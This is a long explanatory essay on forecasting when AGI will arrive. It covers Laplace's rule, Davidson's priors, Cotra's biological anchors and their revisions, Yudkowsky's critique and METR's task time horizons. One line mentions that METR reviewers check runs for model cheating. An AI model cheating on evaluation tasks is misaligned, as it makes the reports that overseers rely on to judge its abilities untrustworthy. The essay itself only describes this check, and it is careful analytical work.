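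The answer depends so heavily on the starting year because the rule uses no other evidence. Setting the formula to one half gives a median wait of n + 1 years, about as long as the search has lasted already. That is 70 more years if the search began in 1956 and 14 if it began in 2012. Each further year of failure adds a year to the median because failure is evidence that the rate is low, since a high rate would probably have produced a success by now. If the rate were known, failure would not change the median wait.

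There are reasonable arguments for either year. People have been trying to build machines that learn since the 1950s, which favours counting from 1956. But if their computers were too slow to show that a good idea worked, we can learn little from those decades of failure about how hard the idea is to find. Sutskever's remark that past breakthroughs needed few processors doesn't settle the matter, because even a few processors in 2012 could do far more than a computer of the 1970s.

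Not knowing the rate also makes the range of likely waits much wider. Under Laplace's rule, the 90th percentile of the wait is 81 times the 10th, compared with 22 times for a known rate. With 2012 as the starting year, the central 80% of the distribution runs from about 1.6 to 126 years. No choice of starting year puts more than a third of the probability on a wait of 5 to 20 years.

### Davidson's forecast from a history of failure

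Davidson (2021) made the most thorough attempt to forecast AGI in this way in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asked what probability of AGI someone should assign if they had been in isolation since 1956 and learned only, once a year, how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had built AGI yet.

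Applied to the 64 years without AGI up to 2020, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected the rule because it starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year, which implies that someone in 1956 should have been 91% sure of AGI within ten years. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects take would have put the figure much lower. The result also depends on how you divide up the time, and counting each month as an attempt instead of each year raises the 91% to 99%.

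His solution was to choose the chance of success in the first year separately. If that chance is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance of success in the next year is

1/(N + n/v).

The number v controls how strongly failure counts. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, the search has even odds of succeeding within the first N − 1 years. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2 and v is 1.

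To choose N, he compared AGI with four other kinds of achievement. He found the comparison with ambitious technologies that an established field of science or engineering set out to build most informative. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and then adjusted for having picked only successes. He cautiously estimated a 25% chance within the first 100 years of effort, or a first-year chance of 1/300. An optimistic reading of the same comparison gave a first-year chance of 1/50.

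He also looked at how often inventions have transformed work and society, which suggested a chance below 1/130. As another check, he applied the method to all the transformative technologies people are trying to build now. If the chance were much above 1/100 for each, the method would predict more revolutions per decade than anyone should expect. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

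With a first-year chance of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 4%. Davidson then replaced calendar years with two other measures of effort. The first counted each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as an attempt. The second counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so there were more attempts before 2036 than when each year counted as one.

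| What counts as an attempt | Low first-year chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall forecast, he gave each kind of attempt a starting weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights to account for the failures up to 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Less optimistic inputs lowered the 2036 figure to 1%, and more optimistic ones raised it to 18%. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared several timeline models, it put the median of this forecast later than 2100.

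Someone who shares Sutskever's diagnosis should give more weight to the first two rows of the table than to the third, which assumes that progress toward AGI comes from bigger training runs. Those two rows give a central estimate of 4% to 8% for AGI by 2036, but that estimate is out of date. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his overall forecast for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, because fewer years would remain for it to arrive.

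The starting year also matters much less when the first-year chance is low. In a rough calculation with a first-year chance of 1/300, the probability of success in the 20 years after 2025 is 5.2% counting from 1956 and 6.0% counting from 2012, whereas Laplace's rule gave 22% and 59%. A forecaster who expected a search to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. Davidson concluded that the long record of failure is a poor reason to think AGI is very unlikely soon. To go much below 5% by 2036, a forecaster must have believed from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

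He checked whether it mattered that AGI might need several advances in a row. He compared a model with sequential steps to one without them, giving both the same chance of success in the first hundred years. The sequential model gave much lower probabilities in the early decades, but after about 50 years the yearly chances in the two models were within a factor of two of each other. The sequential model didn't specify how many steps were left, so by then it allowed for the possibility that there was only one.

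The forecast depends heavily on how many breakthroughs are assumed to be missing. Davidson considered a case where researchers have been looking for every missing part since 1956, and applied Laplace's rule to each part independently. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one part is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. Hassabis could argue that these figures don't apply to the pieces he thinks are missing, because serious work on them began recently or because one insight might supply more than one of them. Davidson called the assumption of independence fairly unrealistic.

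A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer that Epoch AI published in 2022, objected on the forum LessWrong that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, and called the framework useless. The 1 in 300 figure is meaningful when restated as a 25% chance of success within a century, although no experiment in 1956 had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI. But the evidence for 25% rather than 5% or 60% is thin, as Davidson admits, and this number affects the result more than any other.

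Another reader, commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, thought the dates should be earlier. The reader argued that far more people ask when AGI will arrive as it gets closer, so someone who asks is probably living shortly before it arrives. If the number of such people grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling period before AGI arrives. The argument works only if you treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever ask, which many would dispute. It also gives no way to tell whether interest is growing because AGI is close or would have grown anyway.

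Davidson deliberately imagined an isolated person who knows nothing about what AI systems can do, and this is the framework's biggest limitation. He offered the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust, and said that people who trust more direct evidence should rely on it less. He also warned that his way of choosing the inputs might not respond to small changes in the definition of AGI, so we can't use the forecast to tell whether a human-like learner will come before or after an AI that does most office work.

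### How long famous problems stay open

Davidson's fourth comparison was with mathematics, where the record of waiting times is better. Bergal's study for the research group AI Impacts, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used the group's list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020. The list gives the date each conjecture was posed and, if it has been solved, the date of the solution. Averaging only the solved cases would be misleading, because it leaves out the problems that have taken longest. Bergal instead used the Kaplan–Meier method, which doctors use when some patients in a trial are still alive at the end. It counts an open problem as unsolved up to the date of the last update, without guessing when someone will solve it.

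An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely. That implies a chance of about 1 in 170 per year, the figure Davidson took from the study. At that rate, an open conjecture has an 11% chance of being resolved within 20 years.

The curve is close to an exponential, which is what the model of one discovery at a constant rate predicts. If notable conjectures differed enormously in difficulty, mathematicians would solve the easy ones early and the rate would then drop. The close fit suggests that this effect is small, which gives some support to treating past failures to solve a hard problem as uninformative. The support is weak because the curve has few data points in its last hundred years, and several quite different curves might have fitted about as well.

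Bergal also listed reasons to distrust the half-life. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the waits look too short. They may also remember a problem because it went unsolved for a century, which would make the waits look too long.

Davidson considered these data the best of his four sets but the least relevant. Mathematicians know exactly what a proof of a conjecture would have to show, whereas the missing principle of learning has no agreed statement, which should make it harder to find. But the search for it now has far more people and money than a typical conjecture ever had, and researchers need only a method that works, not a proof. The historical rate may no longer hold even for mathematics. Scientific American reported at least two cases in which a language model, with little human help, produced an original and valid proof for a previously unsolved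 problem from the large collection posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### Counting the insights already found

The Median Group, a research group, tried to measure how far the field has come by listing major technical insights in the history of AI and who discovered each one. To separate the effect of new ideas from that of spending more on computing, the group looked for fundamental advances in understanding that let a system do more without using more resources. It then built an interactive model in which the user guesses what share of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take.

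A simplified version of the calculation assumes that insights arrive at a steady pace. If the field found a share f of the insights needed in n years, the rest will take n × (1 − f)/f years. Counting from 1956 to 2025, someone who thinks the field has half of the insights should expect to wait another 69 years. The wait falls to about 17 years at 80% and about 8 years at 90%. To get Sutskever's 5 to 20 years, you would have to believe that the field already has roughly 78% to 93% of the insights it needs.

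This method suits insight-bound progress better than any forecast based on computing power, and it uses evidence that Davidson deliberately left out. It also avoids much of the randomness in waiting for a single discovery. If 25 insights remain and arrive one after another, the relative spread in the total waiting time is 1/√25, or 20%, so luck would hardly matter and nearly all the uncertainty would come from the guess about the share.

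Nobody has a good way to guess what share of the necessary insights has been found. The list can show how many people have found so far, but the share also depends on the total, which researchers will only know once they have finished. Even a small change in the guess, from 80% to 90%, cuts the forecast wait by more than half. Davidson saw it as an advantage of his own framework that nobody has to say what fraction of the steps the field has completed.

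Counting also treats insights as interchangeable, when they differ greatly in size and a historian could record the same advance as one insight or as five. Recent ideas are hard to count because it can take years to see which of them mattered, and leaving them out would make the field look slower than it is. The problem is deeper if Sutskever is right that today's methods lack a basic principle of learning, because some of the insights on the list may then be refinements of an approach that this principle would replace. Researchers could find most of the items on any list drawn up today and still not know how close they are to finding the missing principle.

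## Timelines anchored on computing power

Anyone who predicts when AI will arrive by counting missing insights has to guess how many remain. Forecasters who anchor on computing power try to avoid that guess by treating new ideas as another quantity that grows steadily, like spending and chip performance.

The history of AI gives good reason to base forecasts on computing power. Researchers proposed many of the designs behind modern AI decades before computers were powerful enough to make them competitive. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the best-known forecast of this kind, training compute had grown about ten billion times since 2010, while one common measure of algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Simple formulas called scaling laws also describe well how models improve with scale. Unlike ideas, compute has a standard unit, and its growth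 depends on chip factories, power supplies and budgets that companies plan well ahead.

Individual new methods are hard to foresee, but there are many of them. If a field makes dozens of small improvements every year, luck with any one of them hardly changes the total, just as the wait for 25 insights is more predictable than the wait for one. A forecaster can then extrapolate the total without knowing what next year's improvements will be.

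### Biological anchors

According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* in Astral Codex Ten, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. She answered with a draft of more than 200 pages, usually known as "Bio Anchors". When she released it, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had worked mostly on the structure.

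Cotra forecast *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that could have this effect if many copies of it were put to work. Such a model needn't learn the way a person does, so her milestone differs from Sutskever's human-like learner.

She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained such a model, so she took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computing went into producing a human brain. She counted this in several ways and gave each a weight. The table uses Epoch AI's summary of her figures.

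| Anchor | What it assumes | Central estimate, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks lasting from minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
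| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks lasting from days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were far too low.

Most of the weight went to the three neural-network anchors. For these, the estimate is a product of three numbers:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per example) × (number of examples).

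A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. The number of operations per subjective second came from estimates of how much computing a brain does, and the number of training examples came from the way the need for data grows with the size of a network. Cotra's central inputs are close to 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and 10¹³ examples. With those values, training takes 10³⁴ FLOP if each example lasts 10⁵ subjective seconds, a little over a day.

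The second number, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, was her largest source of uncertainty. It measures how much data a developer needs to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, that takes about a second. For one that runs a company, it might take months, because good and bad decisions can look alike until then. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds. But long tasks may not need long examples. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, pointed out in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his 2021 summary for general readers, that a model that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce an essay by doing so repeatedly.

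The lifetime anchor bears on Sutskever's argument. Cotra thought it too low, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. But a direct count of a brain's activity may be even lower. Greenblatt's estimate for a lifetime was 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If that is right, companies have had enough compute for a lifetime of human learning for years and still can't make a machine that learns like a person. Someone who shares Sutskever's diagnosis can fairly take this as evidence that they lack a method. The other possibility is that evolution did most of the brain's training before birth, in which case the total should include part of the vast amount of computation used by evolution.

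Cotra then projected how much compute a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that varied between anchors. Together, these rates make affordable effective compute grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year after 2025, or tenfold about every two and a half years.

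The last step combines the two estimates. If E(t) is the effective compute that the richest developer can afford in year t, C is the unknown requirement under an anchor, and w is that anchor's weight, then

P(affordable by t) = the sum over all anchors of w × P(C ≤ E(t)).

The weights add up to 0.9, so the curve cannot rise above 90%. It reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

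### How the date moved

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved from 2050 to 2040.

Some of the change came from corrections. She had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which corresponds to about two and a half years at the rates above. But the first reason she listed was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could speed up everything else.

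Cotra's date moved closer partly because she no longer required something very like the ability that Sutskever considers missing, which matters when comparing their dates. She had originally thought that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, and that training this ability might require long examples that use a lot of computing power. Two years later, she had seen little evidence that this training was becoming less demanding. She had decided that the first transformative models probably would not need this ability, and that efficient learners would come later.

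*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) builds a more detailed model on the same foundation. Cotra assumed that hardware and algorithms improve at fixed rates. In Davidson's model, they improve faster when people invest more in research, and AI systems can do a growing share of that research before any of them can do all of it. Better AI then speeds up work on the next generation. This feedback brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043.

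Data on actual growth brought the forecast forward much further. In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs to Davidson's model against Epoch AI's data, and Alexander discussed the results in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026). Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it had grown about 10.7 times a year. Each year, the compute used in training runs had grown 3.6 times and methods had become three times as efficient. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median was 2030.

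A rough calculation shows why the date moved so far. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ is about 10¹¹ times as much. Starting from 2020, developers would reach that anchor by about 2040 with growth of 3.6 times a year, or by about 2031 with growth of 10.7 times a year. The faster rate would also bring the long-horizon anchor forward from 2044 to 2033.

Cotra had been fairly accurate about spending and the price of chips. About three quarters of the shortfall, measured in factors of ten, came from algorithmic progress, which she had put at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. She had said that she spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that programs in 2019 could match a 2012 result with 44 times less compute. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year,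 but she chose a slower rate because she expected researchers to find it harder to optimize for a task with no simple test. Later work found that algorithmic progress appears faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains, and can appear ten times faster than on easy ones.

The best-known forecast anchored on computing power went wrong mainly in its estimate of how quickly people have ideas. A steady rate of 200% would have been as easy to extrapolate as a steady rate of 30%, so this error doesn't show that ideas are unpredictable. But the forecast treated the rates as single fixed numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, had warned that this made it overconfident. Astral Codex Ten notes that the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median.

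The new date of 2030 deserves some caution too. Alexander is reassured that it matches what people in the field now expect, but they have watched the same growth in compute and the same improvements in models, so their agreement adds little evidence. The past six years support the assumption that AI would keep improving as effective compute grew, but nobody has yet tested the other assumption, that 10³⁴ FLOP or any other amount is enough.

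### Closing a gap of six factors of ten

The arithmetic behind all these forecasts is short. Suppose that a milestone needs a million times, or 10⁶, more effective compute than developers have today. If training compute grows by a factor of c each year and algorithmic progress multiplies its value by a, the wait in years is

6 / log₁₀(c × a).

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the gap closes in 5.1 years. The table shows how long it would take at other rates.

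| Growth in compute per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 5.1 |
| 3.6× | 3× | 10.7× (Epoch AI's data) | 5.8 |
| 2× | 3× | 6× | 7.7 |
| None | 3× | 3× | 12.6 |

If growth in compute falls from fivefold to twofold, the wait increases by only about two and a half years, because the calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace. This may overstate their progress, since some of it may depend on having more compute for experiments. In that case, both rates would fall.

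A new insight can raise the rate of algorithmic progress or reduce the gap all at once. A method that made training a thousand times more efficient would remove three of the six factors of ten and, at the original growth rates, cut the wait from 5.1 years to about 2.6. Such insights can only make the date earlier, so forecasts that leave them out will tend to be too late.

Sutskever's missing principle fits neither description because, according to him, no amount of compute would replace it. Cotra did consider "breakthrough" progress that makes an impossible training problem feasible, separately from steady improvement, and the 10% of probability she held back allows for requirements above all her anchors. But holding back probability only lowers the curve's maximum. The model does not estimate when someone might make the missing discovery, so it cannot show the probability rising as the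 search continues.

Such an estimate would be easy to add. Suppose the milestone needs both enough compute and a discovery, that neither affects the other, and that the discovery has a constant hazard rate with a median wait of 10 years. Enough compute is available after 5.1 years, but the chance that the discovery has been made by then is only 30%. If compute grows more slowly and the gap takes 7.7 years to close, that chance rises to 41%. The median date for the milestone is 10 years away in both cases, because enough compute is available before then. Under these assumptions, a forecaster could make a large error about the growth of compute without changing the median.

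### Why the chance might peak before 2030

Many people who anchor on computing power think that AI is more likely to reach the milestone in each of the next few years than in any later year. Patel's 2025 forecast followed this pattern. The reasoning starts from uncertainty about how much effective compute the milestone requires. If that amount is equally likely to fall within any of the next 12 factors of ten, each factor that developers cross has a one-in-twelve chance of being the one at which AI reaches the milestone. The probability for a given year is therefore higher when effective compute is growing faster.

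At 15-fold growth a year, developers cross nearly 1.2 factors of ten annually, so they have about a 10% chance of succeeding in the first year. If they fail for three years, fewer possibilities remain and the hazard rate for the fourth rises to 14%. If growth in compute then drops to twofold a year while algorithms improve as before, the hazard rate falls to 11%, or to between 6% and 7% if compute stops growing altogether.

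Growth in computing power has to slow eventually because it costs so much. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, 77% more than in 2025, with most of it connected with AI. At that growth rate, their spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, or roughly a fifth of American economic output. Investors might fund part of that increase if AI were earning enormous sums, but they could hardly fund many more years of it.

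Electricity sets another limit. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If training compute grew fivefold a year and chips did 40% more work per watt each year, a data centre three years later would need about 43,000 megawatts for a training run of the same length. Companies can spread a run over several sites or extend it, but neither provides another fivefold increase every year. Chip factories take years to build, so a sudden increase in budgets can raise chip prices before it raises supply.

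Opinions differ about when the slowdown will come. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that compute scaling will start slowing in about four years, around 2029, close to Patel's date of 2030. Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. The 2026 budgets are consistent with his forecast, since spending can keep rising while each additional dollar buys less progress, but they make it unlikely that a shortage of money alone will stop the growth of compute next year.

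Cotra's 2022 forecast also fell off sharply, with 3.75 percentage points of probability on each year from 2036 to 2040 and only one point on each year of the 2040s. Readers objected that the drop was too steep. Cotra replied that a boom in spending can't last if it doesn't lead to transformative AI. One reader accepted this but said so sharp a drop made sense only for someone fairly sure that growth would slow right around 2040. Averaging over the possible dates of the slowdown would give a gentler slope, both here and in forecasts that fall off sharply after 2030.

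On the insight-bound view, the peak may not exist. The chance of making a discovery this year depends on how many capable people are looking for it and whether they have the equipment to test their ideas, and much less on whether companies have five times as much equipment as last year. Researchers can go on using the existing data centres when compute stops growing, so a hazard rate of 7% in 2028 could still be 7% in 2035.

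The rate of discovery could even rise after 2030. Companies have little reason to put their best people on risky ideas while scaling pays off, so more researchers might work on them if returns from scaling fell. But the companies also fund much of the search with money that investors expect to earn back from scaling, and a collapse in spending could close laboratories and lower the rate. Sutskever's diagnosis alone isn't enough to tell which effect would be larger, and someone who shares it should have a flatter distribution after 2030 than Patel had in 2025.

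### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach a year after Cotra's draft appeared. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) presents his argument as a series of imaginary conversations, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a human brain does about 10¹³ operations a second, projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010, and concluded that strong AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive around that time.

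Yudkowsky thinks Moravec's forecast failed because when AI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. People can plot the first on a graph but not the second, and they know almost nothing about the third. Without the other two, even a good forecast of available computing power is useless for predicting the date.

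Yudkowsky also denied that the brain is a sensible unit of measurement. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone can see that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He expected that they use computation just as differently, and that people accept comparisons of their computation only because they know too little about either to see how bad those comparisons are. He also expected better methods to keep appearing in the decades before 2050, and Cotra's estimates to be "wildly inapplicable" to whichever method worked first.

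Yudkowsky's best argument concerns how Cotra treated algorithmic progress. If methods become twice as efficient every two or three years, then the methods of 2006 should match any AI of 2021 when given about 50 times as much compute. Yudkowsky found this absurd. In 2006, wider networks brought little benefit and deeper ones didn't train properly, so researchers couldn't turn a large amount of extra compute into better results. The problem remains if the growth rate is corrected to efficiency tripling every year. The methods of 2006 would then get 14 million times as much compute, but they still couldn't have used it. An efficiency multiplier leaves out new ideas like the ones that made deep networks work.

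Karnofsky had already answered much of this a few weeks earlier in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that transformative AI would almost certainly not come from the brute-force training that Cotra priced, that compute was probably not the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could make her estimates far too high. He contrasted Bio Anchors with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on the temperature. Bio Anchors omits factors that everyone knows are important, so it can't identify the most likely year.

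Karnofsky thinks an estimate based on computing power can still limit which forecasts are reasonable. If developers could afford to train a transformative model by brute force in some year, they will probably have built one by then, either that way or by a cheaper method discovered earlier. New methods would therefore make the estimate too late, so it serves as a soft upper bound. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He could sympathize with anyone between 25% and 75% for 2060, but he would ask someone with a lower figure why they expected failure in a world "swimming in compute".

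Yudkowsky argued that the upper bound holds only if the brute-force route would work, and he suspected it wouldn't. He guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky replied that something close to that design seemed a strong contender, and that he wouldn't bet on a new paradigm taking over by 2040.

Events since then have mostly favoured Karnofsky on this point. Models descended from GPT-3 have far surpassed it, and Astral Codex Ten finds no change since 2020 large enough to count as the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky had in mind. The largest change was the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, which affected how long a task they could complete more than it affected anything Cotra had measured. But companies also added reinforcement learning and other methods, so nobody has run the test that Yudkowsky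 described. He was right that the median of 2050 would look too late, although the main reason was faster progress within the existing paradigm.

Sutskever's position here is close to Yudkowsky's. He rejects the condition on which the upper bound depends, at least for the human-like learner. But Karnofsky also argued that if some particular weakness were all that held AI back, money and talent would pour into fixing it, and several decades might be plenty of time to find whatever was missing. This argument does not depend on FLOP. It is an informal forecast of a discovery, and a reasonable one over 40 years.

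Cotra's forecast left out the wait for a missing idea, which mattered little when the compute seemed far away. If the median wait is 10 years, there was a seven-in-eight chance in 2020 that somebody would make the discovery before 2050, her original median. If the compute arrives in 2030 instead, a search with the same hazard rate has only a 24% chance of succeeding between 2026 and 2030. The faster growth that brought the compute-based date forward has removed most of the time for finding a missing idea, so a forecaster who now says 2030 based on compute alone has to be much surer than Cotra was that existing methods are enough.

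## Timelines that extend benchmark trends

Forecasters who rely on computing power have to assume how much of it a milestone would require. Others avoid that assumption by measuring what AI systems can do, fitting a line to the results, and extending it to the level of performance the milestone seems to require.

The best argument for this method is that a trend in measured ability already includes the effect of every past insight. Since 2019, researchers have found ways to make models follow instructions, reason at length before answering and use tools. Hardly anyone could have predicted what those advances would be or when each would come, but someone tracking model performance didn't need to, because each advance raised the scores. As with algorithmic progress, the forecaster only has to assume that useful ideas will keep arriving at about the same rate.

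Benchmark trends also reflect advances that effective compute leaves out, such as methods that can do things older methods couldn't do at any scale.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often extend METR's trend in time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, with length measured by how long skilled people need to complete the task.

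METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR starts with more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can check. It pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

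A model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success comes from the same curve and is much shorter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a gentle curve, with b at about 0.6. On that curve, the model would still succeed about one time in five on tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

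The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line here means that the horizon doubles in a constant time d, growing as 2^(t/d). METR also fitted a straight line to the horizons themselves and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than either.

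A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster than people do. That success rate is an average, and a model's chances can differ widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

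### The latest values

Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

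METR warned on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model, and it was running out of such tasks. In a progress report covering February, METR (2026) called even its expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated". The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings, or well over a year of progress at recent rates.

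METR has since used other kinds of evidence as well. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) chose five difficult tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The 16-hour figure for March 2026 is therefore a rough starting point for extrapolation.

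The speed of the trend is uncertain too. Kwa, West and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, because older models did somewhat worse on the new tasks and recent ones somewhat better. The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days. Several later estimates are close to four months.

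### A second trend

Epoch AI maintains a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its review of 2025, the index combines at least four test results for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. Because some models have taken the same tests, the index can put easy and hard tests on one scale and still rank models that all score near the top on the easy ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

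The best score barely rose between March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126.2, and February 2024, when the leading model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without that kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

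This history complicates the claim that a trend already contains the effect of new ideas. If someone in September 2024 had extended the slower line from the best score by a non-reasoning model, about 133, they would have expected about 145 two years later, which is 21 points too low. The current line includes the effect of reasoning models only because researchers have already invented them. Extending a trend assumes that the next ideas will matter about as much as the last ones, although the forecaster doesn't need to know what those ideas will be.

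The two measures agree reasonably well. In his November 2026 critique *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam notes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. But both measures rely on tasks with answers a program can check, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. A single index also hides differences between subjects. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

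### How far away a month's work is

To extend the trend to a target, a forecaster needs only the current horizon, the target and the doubling time d:

wait = d × log₂(target / current horizon).

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The length of task that a model completes half the time, starting from 16 hours in March 2026, would have to double 3.4 times to reach a month and about 7 times to reach a year.

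| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (late 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (spring 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 196 days | 22 months (January 2028) | 45 months (December 2029) |

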